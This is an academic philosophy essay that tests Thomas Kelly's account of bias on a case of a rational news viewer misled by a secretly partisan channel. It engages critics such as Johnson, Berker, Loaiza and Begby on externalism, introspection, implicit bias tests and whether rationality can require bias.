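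These examples show that a disposition to err in one party's favour could depend on the person's surroundings, but not that such a disposition is what we mean by a person's bias. An internalist can point out that the key keeps its shape whatever happens to the lock. Similarly, Dana and her duplicate share a habit of trusting sources that have a good record. The internalist may say that this habit is all that Dana herself contributes, so any bias of hers must lie in it.

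The trouble with this suggestion is that the habit has no political direction. Kelly argues that a bias is always for or against something, but trusting sources with a good record would lead Dana to one party's opinions in one town and to the other party's in the next. So if Dana has a political bias at all, it must come from the habit together with the channel. The internalist can agree, and conclude that she has no political bias.

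Which of them is right may depend on why we want to know whether someone is biased. Often we want to know whether we can rely on her. If you had to take one person's word on rent caps, you should choose Dana's duplicate over Dana, and facts about the channels are the only basis for choosing. For that purpose, what matters is the disposition that depends on surroundings. At other times we want to know whether someone has let herself down, and then it seems wrong to count her surroundings against her. Kelly's thesis concerns bias in the pejorative sense, so he needs to say that Dana can be open to criticism for a disposition that she isn't to blame for. This isn't absurd, since we criticise people's singing, or their accents in a play, without blaming them, but it makes the criticism milder than it first sounds.

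Johnson's own view falls between the two. She and Louise Antony defend a functional account of bias, on which biases are assumptions that help us choose between conclusions when the evidence fits several. For example, our eyes receive a flat image that could come from many scenes, and the visual system settles on one partly by assuming that light comes from above. Such a bias is neither good nor bad in itself. Johnson calls her approach broadly externalist because the environment helps to make biases what they are. Creatures living over glowing cracks in the sea floor, for instance, would probably assume that light comes from below. But those creatures would also differ from us internally, so the example doesn't show that internal duplicates can differ in their biases.

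Dana's assumption that the channel gives her a fair sample seems to play a similar role to the assumption about light, and her duplicate makes it too. On the functional account, one could say that the two women share a bias that serves the duplicate well and Dana badly. Their surroundings would determine whether the bias was bad, not whether they had it. Kelly would probably not accept this. *In Defense of Bias* (2025), his reply to Johnson and two other critics, argues that many standard cases of bias are not best understood as ways of filling a gap left by the evidence.

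### If the channel changed overnight

Suppose a new owner replaces the editors of Dana's news source with fair-minded ones while she is asleep. The same presenters will read the news tomorrow, but the stories will be a fair sample. If her bias depends on her surroundings, she seems to wake up unbiased. That would be strange, because people don't normally lose their political biases while they sleep.

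An externalist could accept this result, just as we accept that the key can no longer open the door once the locksmith finishes. But a person's political bias seems harder to lose than a key's ability to open a door, and the externalist can give a better response by considering the questions one at a time.

When Dana wakes up, she is still 88% confident of what the old editors taught her about rent caps. She will also judge the new reports partly by how well they fit what she already believes, so at first she may trust them less than she should. So she is still disposed to err in the party's favour on rent caps, and the new editors may need years to change that. But on a question she has never thought about, such as whether to put fluoride in the water, she may have no disposition to err either way. It isn't so strange to say that her bias on this question vanished overnight, because she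 had no opinion on it for the bias to affect.

Another option is to say that Dana's biases depend on where her existing opinions came from, as well as where her next ones will come from. Kelly already gives origins a role in his account of knowledge. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review describes his case of two people who believe, truly but without evidence, that pit bulls are dangerous. One is biased, while the other was born with the belief because evolution favoured those who had it. Kelly argues that only the biased person's belief is true by accident. If Dana's bias depends on the history of her opinions in a similar way, it will last until fair reports have replaced what her old editors gave her. This view would still be externalist, because what her editors once left out is not one of her internal states.

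The externalist can also appeal to history in the opposite case, where an honest channel becomes slanted. If a partisan owner took over the channel at midnight, it would be odd to say that Dana's duplicate was biased the next morning, just as it would be odd to call a traveller biased after one evening of slanted news in a hotel. The externalist can say that bias takes time to acquire and to lose. She then has to give up the simplest version of her view, on which only the present channel matters, but she can still claim that duplicates can differ in whether they are biased.

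### What Dana can learn by looking inward

Suppose Dana wonders whether she is biased and examines her own mind. She remembers checking the channel's facts and changing her mind when the reports changed, and she finds no wish for either party to be right. Her duplicate does the same and finds the same things. Since Dana is biased and her duplicate is not, one of them will be wrong if they reach the same conclusion. Examining their minds more carefully would not help, because neither would find anything that the other lacks.

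This follows from externalism about bias, but it doesn't show that introspection is unreliable in general. In a group of a hundred people, fifty might be unbiased, forty biased because of a fault in their thinking, and ten biased only because of their surroundings. If they could spot every fault in their own thinking, ninety of them would judge correctly whether they were biased. Only the ten people like Dana would be wrong, so introspection would still be a fairly good test.

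Psychologists have found plenty of evidence that people are bad at detecting their own biases by introspection. In *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot* (2023), Kelly makes the stronger claim that introspection is necessarily unreliable for this purpose. He argues that people would be bad at it however their minds worked, so that "even God could not have made us" reliable at it.

His reasons come from the norm-theoretic account, and one can reconstruct them roughly as follows. To find out whether your opinions depart systematically from the truth, you have to compare them with the truth. But when you look inward for the truth about rent caps, you find your own opinion about them, which will match itself perfectly. An archer who thought the target was wherever his arrows landed would never discover his hitch. This argument applies to someone who believes what flatters him as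 well as to Dana, so it covers more cases than the argument from duplicates.

But it works less well for norms about how people think. A reader who notices herself skimming a study because she dislikes its conclusion can see that this is a lapse without knowing whether the study is right. It seems possible that some creatures could notice every such lapse. There could also be a world where every news source was honest and everyone who judged herself unbiased was therefore correct, though it's doubtful that she would have detected anything. Whether these possibilities count against Kelly depends on what he means by reliably detecting a bias through introspection.

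Daniel Greco, a philosopher at Yale, raised possibilities of his own in "Introspecting Bias", an article in a symposium on Kelly's book. In his reply, *In Defense of Bias*, Kelly clarifies his claims about introspection to show that they are consistent with what Greco describes. Kelly also notes that the credibility of some of his claims depends on further empirical research. So the remark about God is probably best read as a claim about what introspection can do by itself, rather than a claim that nobody could ever catch herself being biased.

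### Why other people look biased

People tend to think they are less prone to common biases than others are, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, tested three explanations. One is that people rely more on introspection when they assess themselves. Another is that those who show the effect most strongly may really be less biased.

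Kelly explains the blind spot by what he calls the perspectival character of bias attributions, meaning that whom we should regard as biased depends partly on what we believe about the subject itself. Suppose Dana meets a man who disagrees with her about rents, policing, wind farms and school funding, and always sides with the other party. If Dana is right about these issues, his errors all favour that party. So as long as she keeps her opinions, she has to regard him as biased, even if she knows nothing about how he formed his. He has to think the same about her. This is why people accused of bias so often reply that the accuser is the biased one.

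Psychologists often explain the blind spot by naive realism, which Ballantyne and Dunning describe as people's presumption that they see the world as it really is. That explanation traces the blind spot to an illusion about ourselves. Kelly holds that even someone who reasoned perfectly would show it to some degree, because believing something involves thinking that those who disagree are mistaken. Kelly's explanation fits Dana well, because she and her duplicate would accuse the same people of bias for the same reasons, though Dana would often be wrong where her duplicate was right.

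Psychologists who study the blind spot usually define bias by outcome, as missing the truth by a systematic amount. Ballantyne and Dunning ask whether people judging themselves might think instead about the procedure they followed. If so, Dana could be correctly answering a different question, about her procedure. Her own part in it was fine, and the rest took place in a newsroom she has never seen.

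Dana can still learn about her bias in other ways. Vision scientists discovered our assumption about light by showing people ambiguous pictures, and no one could have discovered it by introspection. Dana could likewise learn about her channel from a researcher who compared the studies its editors aired with all those they could have chosen.

### What tests of implicit bias can measure

If people can't find their biases by looking inward, a psychologist might hope to find them with a test. The best known is the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort things into categories. If someone sorts a man's face into "man or strong" faster than into "man or weak", the psychologist infers that she associates men with strength, whatever she says she believes.

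Loaiza thinks that using the test in this way presupposes internalism. Internalists tend to conflate the claim that a person needs certain internal states to have an implicit bias with the claim that those states are enough. Loaiza accepts the first claim but rejects the second. Kelly can say the same about Dana, since the channel's slant would not affect her if she didn't trust the channel.

Loaiza supports his view partly with experimental results. The psychologists Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg pointed out that a person's scores on these tests can differ greatly a month apart, while averages for whole cities or countries are much more stable. The averages also vary with social conditions. They concluded that the tests measure situations better than they measure people. Loaiza agrees that context matters but thinks they went too far, because people, not situations, act in biased ways.

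These results are weak evidence for externalism in Kelly's sense. Perhaps a person's surroundings keep changing the associations in her head, as the weather keeps changing the temperature of a stone. Two people who were exactly alike inside might then be equally biased even in different surroundings, just as two stones that were exactly alike inside would have the same temperature.

Loaiza also argues that bias involves breaking a norm, and that norms are not mental states. The test would detect an association between "table" and "chair" just as easily as one between "woman" and "weak", but only the second could be a bias. So a psychologist can't tell from reaction times alone which associations are biases. But this doesn't show that duplicates can differ in bias, because the same norm might apply to both. They can differ only if satisfying the norm depends on something outside the person,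 as it does with accuracy.

In Loaiza's own example, Carlos, a young man who takes feminism seriously, sees a car pull out carelessly and exclaims "What a careless woman!" before he has seen who is driving. A duplicate of Carlos in another city would have jumped to the same conclusion on as little evidence, and he would be biased too, even if the driver turned out to be a woman. Dana, by contrast, never jumps to conclusions like that. She and her duplicate would get the same score on any test of their associations, and a psychologist would have to study the television channels they watch to tell them apart.

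## The view that rationality can require bias

Dana and her duplicate have the same evidence, so the same opinions are rational for both. The duplicate can hold them without being biased, but if externalism about bias is true, Dana can't, because in her surroundings holding them amounts to a bias. A case like hers can therefore support Kelly's stronger claim that rationality sometimes requires a person to be biased.

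### The argument

Kelly may put the argument differently, but one can reconstruct it like this:

1. Rationality requires people to form the opinions that their total evidence supports.
2. Dana's total evidence supports the party's side on most of the questions her channel covers.
3. So rationality requires Dana to side with the party on most of those questions, and to go on doing so as similar reports come in.
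4. In Dana's surroundings, anyone who does this is disposed to err in the party's favour, and so is biased toward it.
5. So, while her evidence stays like this, Dana can avoid being biased only by being irrational.

The first premise is evidentialism, the second relies on the stipulation that the editors hide their slant well, and the fourth depends on externalism. An internalist would say that siding with the party can't make Dana biased if it doesn't make her duplicate biased.

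The third step includes future reports because a bias is a disposition. Dana could hold exactly the opinions her evidence supports tonight, yet resolve to settle every new question by tossing a coin. She might then have no lasting tendency to favour the party, but it would be irrational to ignore reports she has good reason to trust.

Only some kinds of irrationality would free her from bias. If she started believing whatever flattered the party, she would be more biased than before, and if she believed the opposite of everything she heard, she would be biased toward the other party.

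We can work out what being unbiased would take. Suppose, as before, that the party is right on half the questions, and that a listener always has the same confidence, c, in its side. Her average error is then:

0.5 × (c − 1) + 0.5 × c = c − 0.5

Dana's confidence is 0.88, which gives the average error of +0.38 from before. The average is zero only if c is exactly 0.5, so to count as unbiased by this measure she would have to favor neither side on every question.

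Moving to 50% confidence would even make Dana more accurate. Statisticians often square errors before averaging them, so that errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. Dana's average squared error is about 0.39, and at 50% confidence it would be 0.25. But she can't see this, because she thinks the party's side is 88% likely to be right. She expects an average squared error of about 0.11 if she keeps her present confidence and 0.25 if she moves to 50%, so as far as she can tell, becoming unbiased would make her opinions less accurate.

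### Two norms that conflict

Genuine norms can conflict, as when stopping to help at an accident would make someone break a promise to be at a wedding by noon. If obeying one norm means systematically departing from another, then on Kelly's account a person can become biased by doing what she ought to do.

The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, who rejects Kelly's conclusion, finds two such norms in his book. One requires people to fit their beliefs to their evidence, and here the reviewer cites Kelly's case of a man called Frank. The other requires beliefs to be true or accurate. The two norms conflict whenever someone's evidence is misleading, and if it keeps misleading her in the same direction, her departures from accuracy follow a pattern.

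The referee in the Public Discourse review, who has to fix a basketball final to save his family, also faces two conflicting norms. His job requires him to treat the teams alike, and morality requires him to protect his family. But he knows about the conflict and can regret what he has to do. Dana can't know about hers, because finding out about the slant would change her evidence, and the two norms would then agree again. Since nobody can knowingly be in Dana's position, none of us can point to a case of rational bias in our own current opinions, which may be one reason why it seems impossible.

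### Who counts as biased

Kelly lists three ways of deciding who counts as biased when norms conflict, which he calls the liberal, relativist and priority views. The descriptions below are rough inferences from those names, and his own formulations may differ.

On the liberal view, a person is biased if she systematically departs from any genuine norm, even if she obeys others. Dana is therefore biased, because she departs from accuracy in the party's favour. This seems to be what Kelly needs, but the view would also count Dana as biased if she somehow made her opinions balanced. They would then lean against the party relative to her evidence by as much as they now lean toward it relative to the facts, so she would systematically depart from the norm of fitting belief to evidence. Rationality would require her to be biased, but she couldn't avoid bias by being irrational either.

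According to the relativist view, people are biased only relative to one norm or another. Dana is biased relative to accuracy and unbiased relative to her evidence, and there is no further fact about whether she is simply biased. In a similar example from Kelly's book, a poll that questions only Louisiana residents about the president is biased if it is meant to show what Americans think, but it may be unbiased as a poll of Louisiana. If Dana's case is like this, the claim that no fully rational person is biased is true relative to one norm and false relative to the other. Kelly's thesis still holds, but it is less surprising, because his opponents may have had a different norm in mind.

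On the priority view, the more important norm takes precedence. Another example from Public Discourse shows why this view is appealing. A mother at a public pool can save only one of two drowning children, and she saves a stranger's son rather than her own daughter because his prospects are better. Most people would think her callous. If she had saved her daughter, the reviewer suggests, we might not call her biased in the pejorative sense, because parents are supposed to favour their children. We would judge a lifeguard differently, because lifeguards are supposed to protect every swimmer equally.

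If fitting belief to evidence is the more important norm for believers, the priority view implies that Dana isn't biased, and the argument fails at its fourth step. But the priority view has trouble explaining why the referee still seems biased, since protecting his family is surely more important than the result of a basketball match. A defender could reply that the norm that matters is the one central to the person's role, and that a referee's role is to be impartial. This reply leaves Dana's case unclear. As someone trying to make up her mind, she can only follow her evidence, but as a voter, or as someone her friends ask about rent caps, she needs to be accurate.

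### Suspending judgment

Dana could apparently avoid bias by having no opinions on rent caps, policing or wind farms. Nobody could then accuse her of holding opinions that lean to one side.

She could try this by refusing to say that she believes the party's side, while remaining 88% confident in it. But her confidence would still be biased, and the bias would show in how she voted. To remove it she would have to move to 50%, which evidentialism forbids as firmly as it forbids wishful thinking. Similarly, a patient who has no reason to doubt a positive result from a good laboratory isn't being careful if he says there is only a 50% chance that it's right.

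In *Biased Suspension of Judgment* (2024), Brett Sherman points out that suspending judgment can be biased, and examines cases involving race. Imagine a landlord who believes white applicants' references, but says of black applicants with equally good references that he can't yet tell whether they would pay the rent. He never forms a false belief about any of them, yet he is clearly biased. Kelly accepts that such cases exist, and clarifies in *Bias Defended* (2024) how his account can accommodate them. The natural explanation is that the landlord systematically departs from the norm of believing what the evidence supports.

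If Dana suspended judgment only when a report suited the party, she would be like the landlord. If she suspended judgment on everything political that her channel reported, she would treat both parties alike, but she would also trust the channel less than other sources with equally good records. One could call this a bias against the channel. It seems a much smaller fault than the landlord's, especially since the channel deserves less trust, although Dana doesn't know this.

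People who think Dana should suspend judgment anyway may be asking for too much. Sherman mainly discusses the sceptic, who doubts, for example, that we can know we aren't dreaming. Kelly interprets the sceptic as accusing us of bias in favour of our ordinary beliefs. Sherman argues that the sceptic cares about whether our evidence is conclusive, not how likely it is that we are dreaming. Similarly, someone might say that Dana should suspend judgment because she can't rule out a slant, however unlikely it is on her evidence. But neither can her duplicate, or anyone else who learns about politics from other people.

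Having no opinion isn't always modest. Tucker's *Dogmatic Withholding* describes dogmatism as roughly a bias that comes from a kind of superiority complex, and applies the idea to people who withhold judgment. A man who stays out of politics because he thinks he is above it could be an example.

### Correcting for a slant she doesn't know about

Dana could instead tone her opinions down in case her channel is slanted, and some of this is rational. The wary listener who started with a 10% suspicion of a well-hidden slant ended up 82% confident rather than 88%. But her average error would still be +0.32, so the correction her evidence justifies removes only a small part of the bias.

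To remove all of it, Dana would have to cancel the slant's effect. Her channel's usual mix of fifteen favourable and ten unfavourable studies multiplies her odds by about 7.6, so she would have to divide them by 7.6 each time.

If someone with a fair channel makes the same correction, her confidence that the party is right will be too low on average. When the party is right, a fair channel will typically air fifteen favourable studies and ten unfavourable ones. The correction leaves her 50% confident when she should ideally be 100% confident, an error of −0.5. When the party is wrong, the channel will typically air ten favourable studies and fifteen unfavourable ones. The correction then leaves her about 2% confident instead of 12%, an error of +0.02. Her average error is about −0.24, whereas without the correction it would be zero.

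So a correction that makes Dana unbiased would make this viewer biased against the party. Kelly calls this kind of error overcompensation, and says that trying not to be biased is a common way of ending up biased. Dana can't tell whether she would be compensating or overcompensating, because her duplicate has the same evidence and a fair channel. She can't even tell which way to correct, since for all she knows, her editors slightly favor the other party.

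### If the evidence allows more than one opinion

So far, the argument has assumed that Dana's evidence supports one particular degree of confidence. Permissivists deny that this is always so, because they think two people can sometimes have the same evidence, disagree, and both be rational. The opposing view, the Uniqueness Thesis, holds that for any body of evidence, there is exactly one rational attitude toward a claim.

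Permissivism could be a problem for the argument because, if it is true, rationality might allow Dana's bias without requiring it. This would be especially awkward for Kelly, who is a permissivist himself. In *Evidence Can Be Permissive*, he argues against the Uniqueness Thesis in reply to Roger White, whose example of the economists at a party inspired Worsnip's.

But Kelly's argument doesn't need uniqueness. Suppose Dana's evidence allows any confidence between 75% and 90% in the party's side. Her average error could then be anything from +0.25 to +0.40. She would have some choice about how biased to be, but she couldn't rationally avoid bias unless the allowed range of confidence included 50%.

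It might include 50% if people can rationally start with very different levels of confidence. Someone who began 12% confident in the party's side would end up at about 51% after hearing the same studies as Dana. If she began at 12% on every question, the channel's slant would nearly cancel her own, and her opinions would be balanced. But she would have to expect the party to be wrong about seven times in eight before seeing any evidence, which looks like prejudice. Dana, moreover, began at 50%, and even if a different starting point would have been rational, she can't now reason as if she had started there just because the result would be more balanced.

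A very generous permissivist could still insist that 50% is rational for Dana, and would then have to conclude that her bias is optional. On questions Dana has heard very little about, rationality might also allow her either to lean toward the party or to suspend judgment, in which case it wouldn't require bias there either. But Kelly claims only that rationality sometimes requires bias, so he can choose the questions on which her evidence is strongest.

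### Why all learning needs some leaning

Some philosophers defend a claim that sounds like Kelly's but is much milder. They think nobody could learn anything from limited evidence without already leaning toward some conclusions.

In *The Importance of Being Partial* (2022), Antony explains this by underdetermination, the fact that any finite amount of data is logically consistent with infinitely many hypotheses. Bread has always fed you, but that is consistent with its poisoning you tomorrow. To expect it to feed you again, you have to assume that the future will resemble the past. David Hume argued that we can't learn this assumption from experience, because we need it to learn anything from experience. Antony also gives the example of children, who master a language by the age of four from speech that would fit many different grammars. Noam Chomsky explained this by proposing that they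 are born ready to consider only some of those grammars. Antony concludes that a mind without any such biases would know less.

Johnson finds the same point in computer science. In 1980, Tom Mitchell argued that a learning program needs inductive biases, assumptions that let it generalise from past cases to new ones. Johnson compares a program without them to Buridan's ass, the donkey in an old puzzle that starves between two identical bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Kelly uses the same example to show that we sometimes have to treat like cases differently.

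If Antony and Johnson are right, rationality requires everyone to be biased all the time. But this doesn't help decide whether Dana is biased in a way that her duplicate isn't. Both women expect the future to resemble the past, and so does everyone who watches the other party's favourite channel. Such assumptions also make learning possible, whereas Dana would learn more about rent caps without her lean toward the party. Nobody criticises people for expecting bread to feed them. Kelly agrees that talk of "inductive biases" usually implies no criticism, and says that his book is mainly about bias in the sense that does imply criticism.

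Antony also explains bad biases as useful biases operating in the wrong environment. For example, children tend to assume that the members of a category share a hidden nature. The assumption may serve them well with tigers, but it can turn into prejudice when they apply it to groups of people. Dana's habit of trusting sources with good records seems to fit this explanation, since it is a good habit that goes wrong because of her editors. But both sides can accept the explanation. Kelly can say the environment makes Dana biased, while his opponents can say it only misleads her.

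One of Johnson's examples is closer to Dana's case. Dr. R evaluates applicants to study mathematics by their test scores alone and avoids any information about their gender. If women score lower because they have had less help preparing for the tests, Johnson thinks one could argue that the evaluation is biased against women, although Dr. R seems perfectly impartial. If test scores were also the only evidence available, Dr. R could be in Dana's position, with no reasonable way to judge applicants that wasn't biased. But Johnson uses "bias" in a neutral sense, so this leaves open whether calling someone like Dr. R or Dana biased is a criticism.

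### Whether it is a criticism

Kelly explicitly claims that rationality can demand bias "in the pejorative sense". His claim would be fairly easy to accept without those words. According to the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kelly holds that a bias in the pejorative sense departs from a genuine norm, while a biased coin departs only from a standard of correctness, namely how often a fair coin lands heads. Kelly therefore needs accuracy to be a genuine norm for believers, and the reviewer denies that it is. If accuracy is only a standard of correctness, Dana is biased only in the non-pejorative sense that applies to the coin.

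Kelly's book contrasts a liar with someone who misleads an audience without meaning to. Both depart from the norm of telling the truth, but only the liar deserves blame. This partly supports Kelly's position, because it shows that a person can depart from a genuine norm through no fault of her own, as he thinks Dana does. But we don't call the honest speaker a liar, so whether someone as innocent as Dana counts as biased depends on whether "biased" implies blame, as "liar" does, or is more like "mistaken", which doesn't.

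Berker thinks that Kelly shouldn't rely on there being two senses. He argues that the distinction fails in both of the places where Kelly needs it. One is Kelly's defence of the norm-theoretic account against counterexamples, such as biases that don't seem to violate any genuine norm. The other is Kelly's reply to the sceptic, which admits that we are biased against the idea that we might be dreaming but says we can know we aren't dreaming. Someone might object that if this admission is a criticism of us, it seems to give the sceptic too much, and if it isn't, it's hard to see why the sceptic should care.

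Kelly's *In Defense of Bias* offers an account of non-pejorative biases and resists Berker's suggestion that people misuse the word whenever they call something biased without evaluating it. Kelly also defends his reply to the sceptic. He had already doubted in the book that the pejorative and non-pejorative uses of "biased" are unrelated in the way that the two meanings of "bank" (the side of a river and a place that keeps money) are.

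Dana's case doesn't depend on who wins this argument, but what Kelly can say about her does. If Berker is right, to call Dana biased is always to criticise her, and Kelly can't appeal to a non-pejorative sense of the word when people find his conclusion hard to believe. If Kelly is right that there are two senses, he still has to show that the pejorative one applies to her. The best evidence that it does is that her opinions fall short in a way that matters. She bases her votes on them, her friends may rely on them, and she would want to change them herself if she found out about her editors. None of this is true of a coin, but it would also be true of someone who had merely been given bad directions.

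## The view that Dana is misinformed and not biased

There is a strong case that Dana is misinformed and not biased. A man who sets his watch every morning by a station clock that runs ten minutes slow will always be late. His errors are as regular as Dana's, and anyone who knew about the clock could predict them. But he is misinformed about the time, not biased toward lateness, because the fault is in the clock.

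On this view, Dana's opinions are predictable because her editors are. If a researcher she had reason to trust showed her the studies her editors left out, she would change her mind about rent caps, just as the man would reset his watch. People with strong political biases are usually harder to correct.

### Misleading evidence without bias

The reviewer of *Bias* who denies that accuracy is a genuine norm for believers supports this view with three examples that, the reviewer says, involve no bias. People once concluded from the evidence they had that the sun goes around the earth. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equally long lines have arrowheads at their ends, and the one whose arrowheads point inward looks longer. If you lived in the Matrix, the simulated world of the film, your experiences would support many false beliefs.

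These examples show that misleading evidence isn't always enough to make people biased, but Dana's evidence misleads her in favour of one political side. The mistake about the sun didn't make people tend to err in anyone's favour on the next question. The illusion always misleads people in the same direction, but nobody gains from it. The Matrix deceives people about nearly everything, but not in favour of one side in their disputes. If its programmers made one party's housing policies look better than they were, its inhabitants would be in Dana's position, and it would no longer be obvious that they were unbiased.

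Another of the reviewer's examples can be adapted into a harder case for Kelly. In basketball, a defender who slides sideways into an attacker's path commits a foul. One referee always calls the foul on the attacker instead, whichever team is attacking. The reviewer thinks this referee is incompetent but not biased, although he departs systematically from the rules. Kelly could answer that the referee is biased in favour of defenders, and a coach who had studied him might well say the same.

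But suppose the referee makes this mistake because his training course taught him the wrong rule. One team runs at defenders more than the others, so it loses games because of his calls season after season. He still doesn't seem biased against that team, even if the people who ran the course taught the wrong rule on purpose to hurt it. They would be biased, and he would be their dupe. Dana's editors use her trust in much the same way. An externalist can reply that the team would be right to object to this referee. But it could also rightly object to a referee with poor eyesight, even if he wasn't biased.

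### Truth as an aim and truth as a norm

The reviewer also tries to explain why misleading evidence doesn't make people biased. Kelly's case against Dana depends on accuracy being a genuine norm. According to the reviewer, internalists about justification will say that truth is only the aim of justified belief, and that people have to pursue that aim responsibly, which means fitting their beliefs to their evidence.

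In other activities too, people can follow the norms and still miss their aim. A surgeon aims to cure her patients. If the hospital's supplier sends contaminated anaesthetic, she may systematically miss that aim for months without breaking any rule of surgery.

One reason to treat belief the same way is that believers would do nothing differently under a norm of accuracy. If Dana resolved to believe only what was accurate, she would believe what her evidence supported, as she already does, because she cannot check her opinions against the facts without relying on evidence.

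Some norms do apply to results, however. Suppose a driver's speedometer reads five miles an hour too low. Every day she drives at what she thinks is the speed limit and breaks it, because the limit applies to the car's actual speed. She has a good excuse, but she needs one only because she broke a rule. Kelly could say that Dana breaks a norm of accuracy in the same way and that her ignorance excuses her. The reviewer could answer that legislators chose to make the limit depend on actual speed, for safety, and that nobody has made a similar choice about belief.

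Ordinary talk doesn't clearly favour either side. We call a false belief wrong however good the evidence for it was, and we expect people to give it up when they learn it is false. But learning this also gives them evidence against the belief, so the norm of fitting beliefs to evidence already explains why they should give it up.

Kelly could accept the reviewer's proposal and revise his view less than one might expect. He could keep his general account of bias and remove accuracy from the list of genuine norms for believers. Most familiar biases would still count as biases, because bigots and wishful thinkers depart from their evidence as well as from the facts. Dana would not count as biased, because she fits her beliefs to her evidence as well as her duplicate does.

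Another of the reviewer's cases, about knowledge, may support the claim that Dana is rational, but it doesn't by itself show that she is unbiased. A man called Truenorth has inherited a reliable sense of direction but has no evidence that he has it. When people at a party blindfold him and spin him around, he points north ten times out of ten. The reviewer says that he is no more rational in believing that he is pointing north than someone who guesses and happens to be right. If reliability that Truenorth doesn't know about can't make him more rational, then a slant that Dana doesn't know about shouldn't make her less rational. Kelly agrees that Dana is rational. It would follow that she is also unbiased only if bias depended on the same things as rationality, which Kelly denies.

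### How far an explication helps

Kelly's account also faces counterexamples that don't involve misleading evidence. Someone might regularly reason as follows: if it has rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it must have rained. This is a fallacy, since a burst pipe could have wet the street. He departs systematically from the rules of logic, but the reviewer thinks this doesn't make him biased.

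Kelly responds to cases like this, including the pupil who makes the same mistake in every long division, by saying that he is offering an explication and not an analysis. An analysis tries to match how people already use a concept. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used "explication" for replacing a messy concept with a clearer one that is more useful for theory. Zoologists did something like this when they stopped counting whales as fish, and they could have accepted that sailors had always called whales fish without changing their minds. Johnson, who offers her own explication, thinks that how well an explication works depends on what we want the concept for.

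The reviewer replies that an explication should depart from ordinary usage only at the margins, and that calling every habitual fallacy a bias is a serious departure. He also thinks Kelly can't treat the rules of logic as mere standards of correctness, like the standard for a fair coin, because we criticise people for arguing invalidly.

Even if Kelly can deal with the fallacies, explication is less help with Dana. Her case is the one in dispute, and he can't settle it by defining "biased" to include her. People who think that a fully rational person can't be biased are using the word in its ordinary sense. If Dana is biased only in an improved sense, they may have been right. Kelly therefore needs some reason, other than the convenience of his theory, to group her with bigots and crooked referees and not with the pupil.

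One possible difference between Dana and the pupil is that Dana treats like cases differently, since she favours one of two equally good policies. But if her evidence supports two claims equally well, she will be equally confident of both, whichever party they suit. So whether she treats like cases alike depends on whether we compare how good the policies are or how good they look on her evidence. Kelly allows that the relevant kind of likeness varies with the context, so this test raises the original disagreement about accuracy and evidence again.

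### What the functional account says about Dana

In her functional account, Johnson starts from how a mind moves from inputs to outputs rather than from norms, and treats a bias as more like a rule of inference than a belief. In her doctoral dissertation, *Cognition and the Structure of Bias*, she describes a social bias as something in the mind that takes one thought, such as that Mary is a woman, and produces another, such as that Mary is unsuited to mathematics. This process mimics generalising from a social group to one of its members.

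People may not know that they follow such a rule. Johnson adapts an example from Daniel Dennett about a chess player who keeps bringing the queen out early. The player is aware of making each move, but is surprised when an opponent complains about the pattern.

The functional account lets us separate being misinformed from being biased. Dana's false belief about rent caps is an output, and a bias would be a rule that helped to produce it. One rule she follows is to trust what her channel reports. This rule doesn't refer to either party, and she would follow it just as readily if the channel favoured the other one. If it is the only relevant rule she follows, the account seems to support the view that she is merely misinformed.

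But after years of watching, she may have picked up another. She has concluded on one question after another that the same party is right, so she would naturally expect it to be right about the next. Suppose she hears that the party opposes putting fluoride in the water, and she starts to lean against fluoride before the channel has mentioned it. She is now judging whether a policy is good by who supports it, much as Ms. O judges Mary's suitability by her sex. That would be a political bias in Johnson's neutral sense, even though Dana learned it from evidence she had reason to trust. A friend could test for it by asking her about fluoride before the channel covers it.

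Johnson's admissions program (Hal in the dissertation, MatGPT in her later article) is a useful comparison. It can become biased against women without being given a rule about them, because the records it learns from reflect how society is organised. Johnson says a program can become biased through innocuous rules and problematic data, which is a fair description of what happened to Dana. Anyone who thinks the program is biased but Dana is only misinformed has to explain the difference. Perhaps we expect to learn something about a person's character when we call her biased, whereas calling a program biased is more like calling a set of scales biased.

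Johnson also criticises theories on which a person's biases consist only of her internal states and processes. Her example comes from Putnam's story about the two planets. If Putnam is right, the duplicates on them don't have the same biases toward what they call "water". But these duplicates differ only in what their biases are about, and both still have a bias. Kelly needs the stronger result that Dana has a bias and her duplicate has none.

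Her discussion of Dr. R, who admits students on their test scores alone, comes closer to that result. The argument that this method is biased against women depends on why women score lower. The analogous question about Dana is why she tends to side with one party. She does so because her editors are loyal to it, whereas her duplicate does so because the party has mostly been right. If such explanations help determine what biases people have, Dana could have a partisan bias that her duplicate lacks.

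Any slant of Dana's own would still be a bias only in the neutral sense, and Johnson would need a further theory to judge whether it was a bad one. She acknowledges that her account also has some trouble with biases such as clinging to the status quo when the evidence clearly favours a change. But the account gives little support to the idea that only Dana's sources can be slanted.

### Prejudice without bad reasoning

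Philosophers have had a similar argument about prejudice. Begby, in *The Epistemology of Prejudice*, discusses Nomy Arpaly's example of Solomon, a boy who grows up in an isolated farming community and believes that women are much worse than men at abstract thinking. The people around him say so, and none of the women he knows has shown any talent for it. Arpaly and Miranda Fricker, who also uses the example, agree that he isn't to blame for this belief. Then he goes to university and studies with women who are very good at abstract thinking. Arpaly and Fricker say that he is prejudiced if he doesn't change his mind.

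Begby thinks that Solomon could keep his belief without reasoning badly. Solomon only has to believe that women are worse on average, not that every woman is worse than every man. Since he also knows that universities select people for their intelligence, he would expect the women he met there to be clever.

For example, suppose Solomon falsely believes that men score 100 on average for abstract thinking and women score 90, with about two thirds of each group within 15 points of its average. Suppose also that the university admits everyone who scores above 120. He should then expect male students to average about 127 and female students about 126, so finding that the women in his classes were as able as the men would hardly count against his belief.

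Solomon should pay more attention to how many women there are at his university. If his belief were true, about 9% of men and 2% of women would qualify, so only about one student in five would be a woman. Suppose his first seminar is a fair sample of the students and has ten men and ten women. That split is about 87 times as likely if the sexes are equally able as it is if he is right. So Begby is right that meeting clever women at a university needn't refute the stereotype, but Solomon would have to explain why there were so many. Begby has since accepted that enough such encounters would make the belief irrational.

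Begby's book *Prejudice* has a similar case about a boy called Jonny. According to Robin McKenna's review, most of the students in Jonny's maths class are boys, and teachers and other adults often tell him that boys are better at maths. Begby argues that Jonny may be justified in believing them.

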